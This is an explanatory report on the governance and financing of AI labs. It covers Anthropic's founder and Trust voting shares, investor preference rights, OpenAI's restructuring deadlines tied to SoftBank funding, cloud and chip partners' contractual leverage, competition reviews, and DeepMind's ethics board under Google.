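Rijo found in the exhibits to the registration statement that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This keeps competitors from gaining votes at Anthropic, but it also weakens anyone who leaves in protest. OpenAI's staff had power in November 2023 because they could threaten to move to Microsoft together. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but they would lose their Class E votes if they carried it out.

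### Founders at other labs

Musk now has the kind of control over xAI that his co-founders denied him at OpenAI. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and Musk holds shares that carry ten votes each, which give him a large majority of SpaceX's votes. No group of fellow founders can outvote him, and no trust picks most of SpaceX's directors. Ya Libnan contrasts Musk's position with Amodei's at Anthropic, where Amodei needs at least three colleagues to agree with him.

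Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in 2023, reportedly has even more direct protection at Thinking Machines Lab, the company she founded in 2025. Press reports that year said her vote on the board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined, and that the founding team's shares carry 100 votes each. Delaware law lets a charter give one director more votes than another. If the reports are right, the other directors can't dismiss her the way OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, even if they all want to. Neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has published its voting terms.

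### What research on unequal votes has found

Unequal voting rights have become common among newly listed companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%. Adams and Ferreira give a somewhat lower figure for 2025, presumably because they count a different set of companies.

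Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This counts against the view that founder control ruins companies, but it doesn't show that unequal votes improve performance. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most from investors, so they are probably more likely to get special shares. A few enormous successes can also pull up the average. And if investors pay less at the listing for shares with weak votes, later returns may look good even when the company does no better than its peers.

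Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control after losing touch with the business. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) followed US companies with two classes of stock for longer and matched them with similar single-class companies. The two-class companies started with higher valuations, but on average they lost this premium within six to nine years and then traded at a discount. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported a similar pattern in a 2018 study of 157 listings. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a significant discount to those whose special shares expired on a set date.

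Neither study randomly assigned voting rights. Founders who accept an end date may differ from those who refuse one, and companies drop out of the data when they fail or someone buys them. The studies also measure market value, which could fall because a company sacrificed profit for safety. Still, they give some reason to prefer an end date, and Anthropic's share doesn't have one. Six to nine years after the company's listing would be 2032 to 2035, when most of the founders could easily still work there.

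### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

The case for giving founders extra votes is that public investors may punish a company for being careful. Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. It also says that it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions suggest that the founders will sometimes give up revenue, but because they made them without extra votes, the decisions don't show that such votes were needed.

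The Class F share may also add less protection than one might expect from its 50.1%. The Trust already elects a majority of the board, so without the founders' share, public investors could have won at most three of the seven seats. They could not have taken over the board and ordered it to release models faster. Three directors would still have had some power, especially when a Trust seat was empty and the board could split three to three. Investors with enough votes could also have blocked a merger or a charter change.

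The share is very effective at stopping public investors from checking the founders. Shareholders who want the company to be more careful lose their votes along with those who want it to pursue profit more aggressively. Ya Libnan points to Meta, which resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Zuckerberg's supervoting stock meant that these shareholders could not win a vote without his support. Similarly, a fund that thought Anthropic was taking reckless risks could sue or sell its shares, but it couldn't elect even one director over the founders' objection.

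The founders also have financial interests. At the $83 offer price, each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion, of which about $4 billion would remain after the promised gifts. The gifts weaken the personal motive to raise the share price, but a founder who cares about the charities may still want the stock to rise before the charities receive it.

Requiring four founders to agree answers part of the objection that Sutskever and Brockman made in 2017, because no founder can use the share alone. How much this restrains them depends on whether they are willing to vote against each other. The seven left OpenAI together, have stayed together for more than five years and include a brother and sister. These ties make it harder for investors to divide them, but also make it less likely that four would vote to stop Dario Amodei.

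## What investors are promised, and how deadlines give them leverage

Anthropic's public stockholders cannot outvote its founders, but the investors who funded its growth as a private company never relied mainly on votes. Venture investors often protect their money through the terms of their shares and let founders, a charity or a trust choose most of the directors. They can also attach conditions to money they have promised but not yet paid, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024 and 2025.

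### Who gets money first in a sale

Venture investors typically buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the ordinary shares of founders and staff lack. One is the liquidation preference. If the company is sold or closes, preferred holders receive a fixed sum before ordinary shareholders receive anything. A "one-times" preference returns what the investor paid. Preferred holders can also convert their stock into ordinary shares, and they do so when that would pay them more.

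Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 20% of a lab, with a one-times preference. If the lab is sold, the investor can take either up to $100 million before other shareholders receive anything or 20% of the sale price, whichever is larger.

| Sale price | If the investor keeps the preference | If the investor converts | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $80 million | $16 million | $0 |
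| $300 million | $100 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $200 million | $800 million |

The two choices pay the investor the same amount if the lab sells for $500 million, the value the investment put on the whole lab ($100 million ÷ 0.20). The preference therefore matters only if the lab sells for less than that. Some more generous contracts let the investor take the preference and then a share of the rest. Under such a contract, the investor would receive $140 million from the $300 million sale.

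A preference can set an investor against a lab's mission when the lab is struggling. Suppose a large company offers $120 million for the lab and plans to end its public research. If the lab refuses, it has an even chance of being worth $400 million or nothing. Refusing is therefore worth $200 million on average, which is more than the offer. But the investor would get $100 million from the sale and only an even chance of $100 million otherwise, so it will want to sell. The founders and any charity with ordinary shares will want to carry on, because they would get $20 million from the sale but would have an even chance of $300 million if the lab refused.

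Anti-dilution protection covers a different risk, that the company later sells shares more cheaply. Say the lab has 100 million shares and the investor bought 20 million of them at $5. The lab then raises $50 million by selling 20 million new shares at $2.50. Without protection, the investor's stake falls to 16.7%. A "full ratchet" treats the investor as if it had also paid $2.50, so its preferred stock converts into 40 million shares, or 28.6% of the lab. The more common "weighted-average" formula takes account of how many cheap shares the lab sold:

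new price = $5 × (100 million + 10 million) ÷ (100 million + 20 million) ≈ $4.58

The 10 million is the number of shares the new money would have bought at the old price. The investor's stock now converts into about 21.8 million shares, or 17.9% of the company. Either adjustment dilutes ordinary stockholders. A charity with 25 million shares would own 20.8% if the investor had no protection and 17.9% under a full ratchet.

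### Vetoes, board seats and the need for cash

Protective provisions bar a company from taking certain actions without the consent of a class of investors. These actions often include selling the company, issuing stock that ranks ahead of the investors' own, borrowing large sums and changing the charter to their disadvantage. Investors may also elect a director, who sees the board's papers and has one vote. Information rights entitle them to regular accounts and budgets, which a private company doesn't have to publish.

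None of these rights lets investors order a lab to release a model, but a veto gives them much more power when the lab is short of cash. In the example, the founders might want to turn down the $120 million offer and raise money from a new investor who insists on being paid first. If the existing investor refuses consent, a sale may be the only way to pay the staff. The directors could then accept the offer even if a charity had appointed all of them.

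Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, two finance economists, examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms for *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003). The contracts set cash-flow rights, votes, board seats and liquidation rights separately, and often made them depend on measurable results, such as profits or a regulator's approval of a product. If the company did badly, the venture firms generally gained full control. If it did better, the founders kept or regained more control rights. If it did very well, the investors kept their claim on the profits but gave up most of their control and liquidation rights.

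Most of these contracts date from the 1990s, and the companies were ordinary start-ups, not labs under a charity or a trust. But the pattern fits several cases in AI and outside it. MPower's directors handed control to two funds when the student lender ran short of cash. Anthropic's investors accepted much weaker rights in 2026, when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors could bargain far harder over a mission lock after a bad year, even if it looks secure while the company is booming.

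### The investors' director at Anthropic

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it also gave investors in that year's large funding round and later rounds their own board seat. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted investors' views directly represented. The seat went to Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at the venture firm Spark Capital.

The investors' director could have had more power than a single vote gives. Loops notes that earlier versions of the charter required approval from either that director or 61% of the board for certain matters. Anthropic added this clause after 2023, and it was in the charter by March 2025. On a five-member board, 61% means four directors, because three are only 60%. Three directors elected by the Trust would have been a majority, but they would still have needed the investors' director or another director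 to approve these matters.

The threshold would also have limited the Trust after the board grew to seven, since four of seven directors are 57% and five votes would have been necessary. If the clause was still in force in April 2026, when the Trust's directors first became a majority, they still needed the vote of a director elected by the stockholders on the matters it covered. A confidential Investors' Rights Agreement listed those matters, so outsiders can't tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive, which would have been a serious limit on the Trust, or only financial matters such as large loans.

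Investors also had a say in any change to the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier charter under which amending the rules on the Trust's stock required approval from at least 75% of the board and a large stockholder vote. One way to win the stockholder vote was to get separate approval from the founders and each of two groups of preferred stockholders, so either group of investors could block that route.

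The 61% clause was gone from the charter by September 2026. According to loops, the investors kept one smaller right. The board could issue new stock by a simple majority, but anti-dilution protection applied if the investors' director did not approve certain stock issuances, such as those for a new employee option plan. Loops thinks the Investors' Rights Agreement probably gave that director other powers.

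The listing then ended the separate investor seat. Ya Libnan reports that holders of the founders' Class F share and the public Class A shares together elect the three directors the Trust doesn't elect. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement lists five classes of stock, none of them preferred. Preferred stock usually converts into ordinary stock when a company goes public.

Razavi stayed, and Ciobanu (2026), in *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran*, describes her as the only outside investor on the board after the listing. She presumably holds the third of the seats that the Trust doesn't fill. If so, the founders can now decide whether she is re-elected, whereas her seat used to depend on the investors. Her knowledge of the business and her firm's interest in it haven't changed, but she has less protection if she opposes the founders.

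### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors used conditions on their funding to press for a change they could not vote for. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* relays a Wall Street Journal report that investors could withdraw their money if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company as it intended. The deadline was two years, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*. Some press reports said instead that the investment would turn into debt. In either case, OpenAI could have owed investors $6.6 billion in October 2026, while it was still losing money.

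Less than three months after that round, OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, Hays (2024) connected the plan to the company's need for more money from investors.

On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank attached a condition to a much larger investment. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money, and planned for other investors to supply $10 billion of that. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances, and $10 billion otherwise.

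An economic waterfall is the order in which a company pays its owners. At OpenAI, it included the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's claim on everything above them. Under the published terms, SoftBank therefore required a new division of the money but did not explicitly require the nonprofit to give up its power over the board.

Press reports put the possible loss lower than the filing did. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference. NBC Philadelphia reported that the other investors would still contribute $10 billion, leaving a round of $30 billion. But in its filing, SoftBank firmly committed only $20 billion if the condition failed, half of the full amount.

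SoftBank first bought rights that would convert into preferred shares with a one-times liquidation preference once OpenAI met the condition. Those shares would automatically become common stock if OpenAI went public. With the new money, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, so the preference would matter mainly if someone later bought the company for less than that, as in the invented sale.

On October 25, 2025, Reuters (2025) relayed a report that SoftBank's board had approved the rest of its investment as long as the restructuring went through. The recapitalization closed three days later, about nine weeks before the main deadline and almost a year before the 2024 investors could have reclaimed their money. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, completing the $30 billion it had promised from its own funds, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment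 in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors added $11 billion, for a total of $41 billion, and SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI.

On February 27, 2026, SoftBank promised to invest a further $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. It did not ask for another change of structure; SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions".

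### How far the deadlines drove the change

The deadlines made it very expensive for the nonprofit's board to keep OpenAI's structure. Under the terms in SoftBank's filing, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of new money, and it might also have had to return $6.6 billion. The total is about seven times its 2024 revenue, which PYMNTS puts at $3.7 billion. OpenAI might have found some of the money elsewhere, but its lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" in its recent rounds had declined to invest because of its structure. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* points out that this contradicts an earlier press report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than was available. The lawyers were also arguing for the restructuring, so they had a reason to stress how badly OpenAI needed it.

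Still, the deadlines explain when OpenAI restructured better than why it wanted to. OpenAI already intended to restructure when the 2024 investors set their conditions, and its managers agreed to all of them. Managers who want a change may even welcome a deadline, because it lets them tell a reluctant board that refusing will cost billions. There is no public evidence that Altman sought the conditions for this purpose, but they strengthened his case.

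The deadlines also gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware leverage. OpenAI needed to close the deal by a certain date, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it well into 2026, so the threat of a lawsuit was enough to put pressure on the company. The company gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, five weeks after it signed the SoftBank contract.

That concession doesn't seem to have cost OpenAI any of the promised money. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed", and SoftBank later paid in full. The attorneys general stopped the transfer of control but let OpenAI remove the profit caps, which was the part SoftBank's condition covered. This suggests that OpenAI's December 2024 plan took more from the nonprofit than its largest new investor required.

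Investors may still have preferred a company without the nonprofit's control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who advises on start-up funding, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that removing that control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. SoftBank had fixed its price before the nonprofit decided to keep control, so its payment doesn't show how much of a discount a new investor would have wanted for accepting that control. But SoftBank accepted the nonprofit's control again in February 2026, when it was free to refuse.

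### What public stockholders can do

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, calls a company a "controlled company" if a single person, group or organization has more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company can skip some of the usual rules, including those requiring a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, not because of the founders' votes.

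A buyer of Anthropic's Class A shares gets few of the protections that private investors usually negotiate.

| | Typical preferred investor in a private company | Class A stockholder at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Receives a fixed sum first, or converts | Shares equally with other ordinary stock |
| Later sale of cheaper shares | Anti-dilution protection | None |
| Directors | May elect one as a class | Votes on three, but the founders can decide the result |
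| Vetoes | A negotiated list | Only where the law gives the class its own vote |
| Information | Private accounts and budgets | Published accounts and disclosures |
| Leaving | Needs a buyer, and often the company's consent | Can sell on any trading day |

The law gives public stockholders some rights that the founders can't vote away on their own. In Delaware, a class of stock generally votes separately on a charter amendment that would harm its particular rights, so the founders' Class F votes wouldn't count when Class A votes. Stockholders can demand certain company records if they have a proper purpose. They can also sue directors for disloyalty or, if their stake is large enough, under the PBC statute. KSL reports that directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the Trust's special share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

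Buyers can also sue over a misleading prospectus. Since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may cost them money, they could hardly claim later that the company had hidden this risk. The warning gives some protection to directors who delay a profitable model, but it wouldn't excuse a false statement about how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

Stockholders can't remove the Trust's directors, force a sale or decide when a model is released. They also don't choose the members of the board's safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed for its listing, those members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold Trust seats.

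Investors bought the shares despite these limits. According to Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026), Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and then sold at $83, about 6% above the top of the range. Anthropic reported that the banks running the sale also bought all 147 million additional shares they had an option on. The offer price was far above what private investors had paid, so holders of preferred stock gave up little when they lost the right to get their money back first.

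The restrictions may have lowered the price, even though it was high. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the details to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. It thought the score could fall much further than it could rise, partly because it didn't yet know whether the Amodeis would get founder control. Buyers may have disliked the terms but accepted them to get a share of Anthropic's growth. A 5% discount on a $1.5 trillion company would be about $75 billion, but nobody could detect it in a price that depended so heavily on guesses about future AI revenue.

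## Cloud and chip partners as owners: control by contract

Amazon, which owns about 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google both hold the company's Class N stock. Unlike Class A stock, it normally carries no vote in general stockholder elections, and neither Amazon nor Google elects a director. But both sell Anthropic computing power that it can't easily replace, and their contracts give them rights that their shares don't.

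### Power without votes

Few companies can supply computing on the scale a leading lab needs, so they can ask for terms an ordinary investor could not get. A supplier may insist that the lab buy only from it, or get its permission before working with anyone else. It may take a license to the lab's models and research, or a share of its revenue. If the supplier is also an investor, it can invest its money in stages, as the lab installs more of the supplier's chips or reaches sales targets.

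In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms, usually without identifying which company had which. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. A supplier with this access may know more about a lab than some of the lab's directors do.

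The study also describes "circular spending", in which a lab must spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab promises to buy the same amount of computing from it. If the computing costs $2.5 billion to provide, the investor's net cost for its stake is $2.5 billion. The lab gets the computing it needs but has little of the money left to spend with another supplier. One cloud company noted internally that it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

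### Microsoft's terms at OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the best-known of these partnerships in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which lists Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further sum in October 2024. These totalled more than $13 billion and made Microsoft OpenAI's largest investor.

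Microsoft got little formal say in governance for this money. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. Its voting rights in the business covered only the usual investor protections. OpenAI decided which models to build and what research to pursue.

The commercial terms were much stronger. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to use it. Each company paid the other a share of its revenue from that technology. During the crisis of November 2023, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

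Microsoft's hold on OpenAI began to loosen when it could not build data centers fast enough. It told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", according to the FTC. In January 2025 it replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI could get the capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft had also given OpenAI waivers to build more capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training.

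### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in 2019 it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft would then have no right to the new system, and its license to the older ones might soon be worth very little. On paper, this gave the nonprofit's directors great power over the company's largest investor.

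OpenAI's public definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. Willison cites a report in The Information that a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to the FTC study, Microsoft's own profits were reportedly capped at $92 billion. Under the 2023 test, Microsoft could lose its rights only once OpenAI could earn enough to pay Microsoft nearly everything it was due. The board could no longer end those rights by declaring that a highly capable but unprofitable model was AGI.

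The October 2025 agreement changed who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name the experts or explain who would choose them. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if the panel agreed that AGI had arrived, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI didn't explain who would judge the guardrails.

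In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, they removed most of the terms that depended on that definition and process. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is probably right for the payments and the main license. It is less clear for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, those rights last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first, and the April announcement doesn't mention them.

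OpenAI's board never declared AGI, so nobody knows whether it could have enforced the exception against Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's computers. The exception still gave OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft wanted it removed.

### What each side gave up

The table follows the main terms through the two large revisions. An API is the channel through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

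| | 2023 agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 and includes AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who supplies OpenAI's computing | Microsoft only | Any supplier, but OpenAI must buy $250 billion more from Azure | Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Azure only | API products on Azure only, other products anywhere | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
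| Revenue shares | Each pays the other | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |

In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. It also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies, release certain models for anyone to download and offer API access to US national security agencies on any cloud. OpenAI gave up the AGI exception for models and products and promised the $250 billion in purchases. Microsoft, which had not been allowed to pursue AGI without OpenAI, could now do so alone or with others, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Until AGI arrived, any such work using OpenAI's technology had to stay within limits on computing power.

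Timing explains much of what Microsoft gained. The talks took nearly a year and were reportedly tense, and the new agreement lifted a 2019 limit on OpenAI's ability to raise capital, Fortune reported. OpenAI needed that change to complete its recapitalization, and SoftBank's deadline was two months away, while Microsoft had no similar deadline. Microsoft could not have imposed the restructuring or stopped OpenAI's research, but its ability to refuse to sign was enough to win rights that the nonprofit had originally kept from every investor. This is the best public evidence that a partner used contractual leverage on a matter central to OpenAI's mission. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI got a lot in return and may have cared less about the exception by then.

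The balance had shifted by April 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use a large amount of Amazon's Trainium chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but didn't go to court. A lawsuit might have damaged OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owned and which was one of its largest customers. The Decoder reports that Nadella and Sam Altman negotiated the new terms themselves.

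Microsoft lost its exclusive license and its monopoly on selling OpenAI's API products. This exclusivity had made it hard for OpenAI to reach companies that use Amazon's cloud. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. It also secured payments from OpenAI that no declaration about AGI could end early, though their total was capped.

Both companies now depend heavily on the partnership. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total, and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. If Microsoft withheld computing to force a decision on OpenAI, it would risk that revenue as well as its stake.

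### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Anthropic has spread its business across several suppliers, all of which now own part of the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares have the same financial rights as Class A shares, but Amazon can't vote the Class N shares it holds. If it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

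After the November 2026 offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, before a small dilution from the banks' extra shares. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, those stakes would be worth about $219 billion and $201 billion. Much of Amazon's stake came from notes, a form of loan, that converted into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the value of those shares at $152.8 billion at the offer price. Rijo reports that Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12%. Amazon owns more than that, so the cap presumably counts shares on some other basis.

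The computing contracts are probably more important than these shares. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Having three suppliers protects Anthropic if one of them raises prices or cuts it off. But the fixed payments weaken that protection, because Anthropic would still owe them if it moved its work to another supplier.

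They also put pressure on the company to keep selling. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that computing and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, mostly because revenue grew faster than the capacity the company had ordered. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, its revenue might fall but these bills would not, and the directors would notice even if no supplier complained.

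Some of the suppliers' money also came with conditions. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depended on computing capacity. A revenue target could make caution more expensive, because a lab that delayed a model and missed the target as a result would lose the investment as well as the sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever close to missing one.

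The stock-market listing removed some of these conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, which cut the remaining conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chip maker AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid half at once. Zinner points out that these purchases brought forward $12.5 billion that Anthropic already expected, without adding to the total. Anthropic no longer has to meet any milestone to receive that money. He also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

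### Broadcom's notes, and what happens on default

Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases them to Anthropic. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only to pay the rent on that equipment. Anthropic never receives cash. Instead, when a quarterly payment falls due, it can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later. The notes could cover about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares.

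The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9% and about $1.90 billion at 13%.

If Anthropic missed a rent payment, a large part of the remaining rent could fall due immediately, and Anthropic might not be able to pay it with the notes, a loan meant to help with the rent. Broadcom would also have a claim on cash that Anthropic placed in a restricted account in April 2026.

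Under a separate deal, Anthropic could lose the chips themselves. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of this debt, with its own losses reportedly limited to $29 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It could then presumably offer the capacity to another lab. Google, which sells models that compete with Anthropic's, has a similar role at Lake Mariner in New York, one of the data centers built for Anthropic. If Fluidstack, which rents the building, stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

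A supplier would probably prefer to negotiate. Broadcom expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027, and a default could cost Broadcom billions of dollars under the guarantee. Broadcom might overlook a missed payment in return for a higher interest rate, more shares or cuts to work that earns no money, which could include safety research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace the directors, but the new directors would have to deal with the same unpaid bill. MPower's directors were in much the same position in 2025.

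None of this is likely soon. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, more than the $70.7 billion in commitments that Zinner calculates are due in the year after September 2026. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, so it will have to keep growing or raising money to pay them. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's two roles, as supplier and lender, create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to computing.

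### What the competition authorities concluded

The FTC staff warned that the contracts could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and could leave other developers short of computing power. They did not decide whether the partnerships were illegal or harmed competition. They also observed that partners had used some of their rights to influence a lab more than others. Because the published version of the staff's report omits names and redacts many of the documents it quotes, readers can't tell which rights a partner used.

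In December 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because Microsoft may have helped secure Sam Altman's return as chief executive the month before. UK law recognizes three levels of control: "material influence" over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger, which the CMA may investigate.

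Fifteen months later, after reading internal documents from both companies, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing, so the decision might have been different if Microsoft had kept its exclusive right to supply new capacity. The CMA also said that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger, and that this did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns. In 2024 it had looked at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic without opening an in-depth investigation of either.

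Microsoft acknowledged during the review that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. By the time of the review, it was too late for the CMA to investigate how Microsoft had acquired that influence. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing on sale in the UK.

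## When a larger company takes in the lab or its staff

OpenAI could renegotiate with Microsoft because it was still a separate company and could take some of its business elsewhere. A lab that sells itself gives up that bargaining power, and the buyer can then drop a promise about the lab's governance whenever it wants, unless someone the buyer doesn't control can enforce it.

### DeepMind's ethics board

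Before selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. They later said that Google had also agreed not to use it for military purposes. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement reportedly gave the ethics board control over any AGI that DeepMind built.

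If that report is right, the ethics board rested on a contract. But the companies kept the text private, so outsiders don't know how the board was supposed to reach decisions or who could sue if Google ignored it. The most obvious people to enforce the contract were the founders, who now worked for Google.

The board did very little. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a single meeting of a safety council at SpaceX, attended by Musk, Reid Hoffman and Google's leaders. Musk apparently concluded that the council was worthless, and by the end of 2015 he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a competitor. A former DeepMind employee told Business Insider in 2021 that the ethics board had never met. The two accounts may describe different bodies, but neither describes any supervision.

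### The attempt to leave Google's structure

Google reorganized in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, and DeepMind's leaders began to seek more independence within it. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman describes a plan for a "global interest company", which would have had independent trustees as well as an ordinary board. The name had no legal meaning, so DeepMind also needed an existing legal form.

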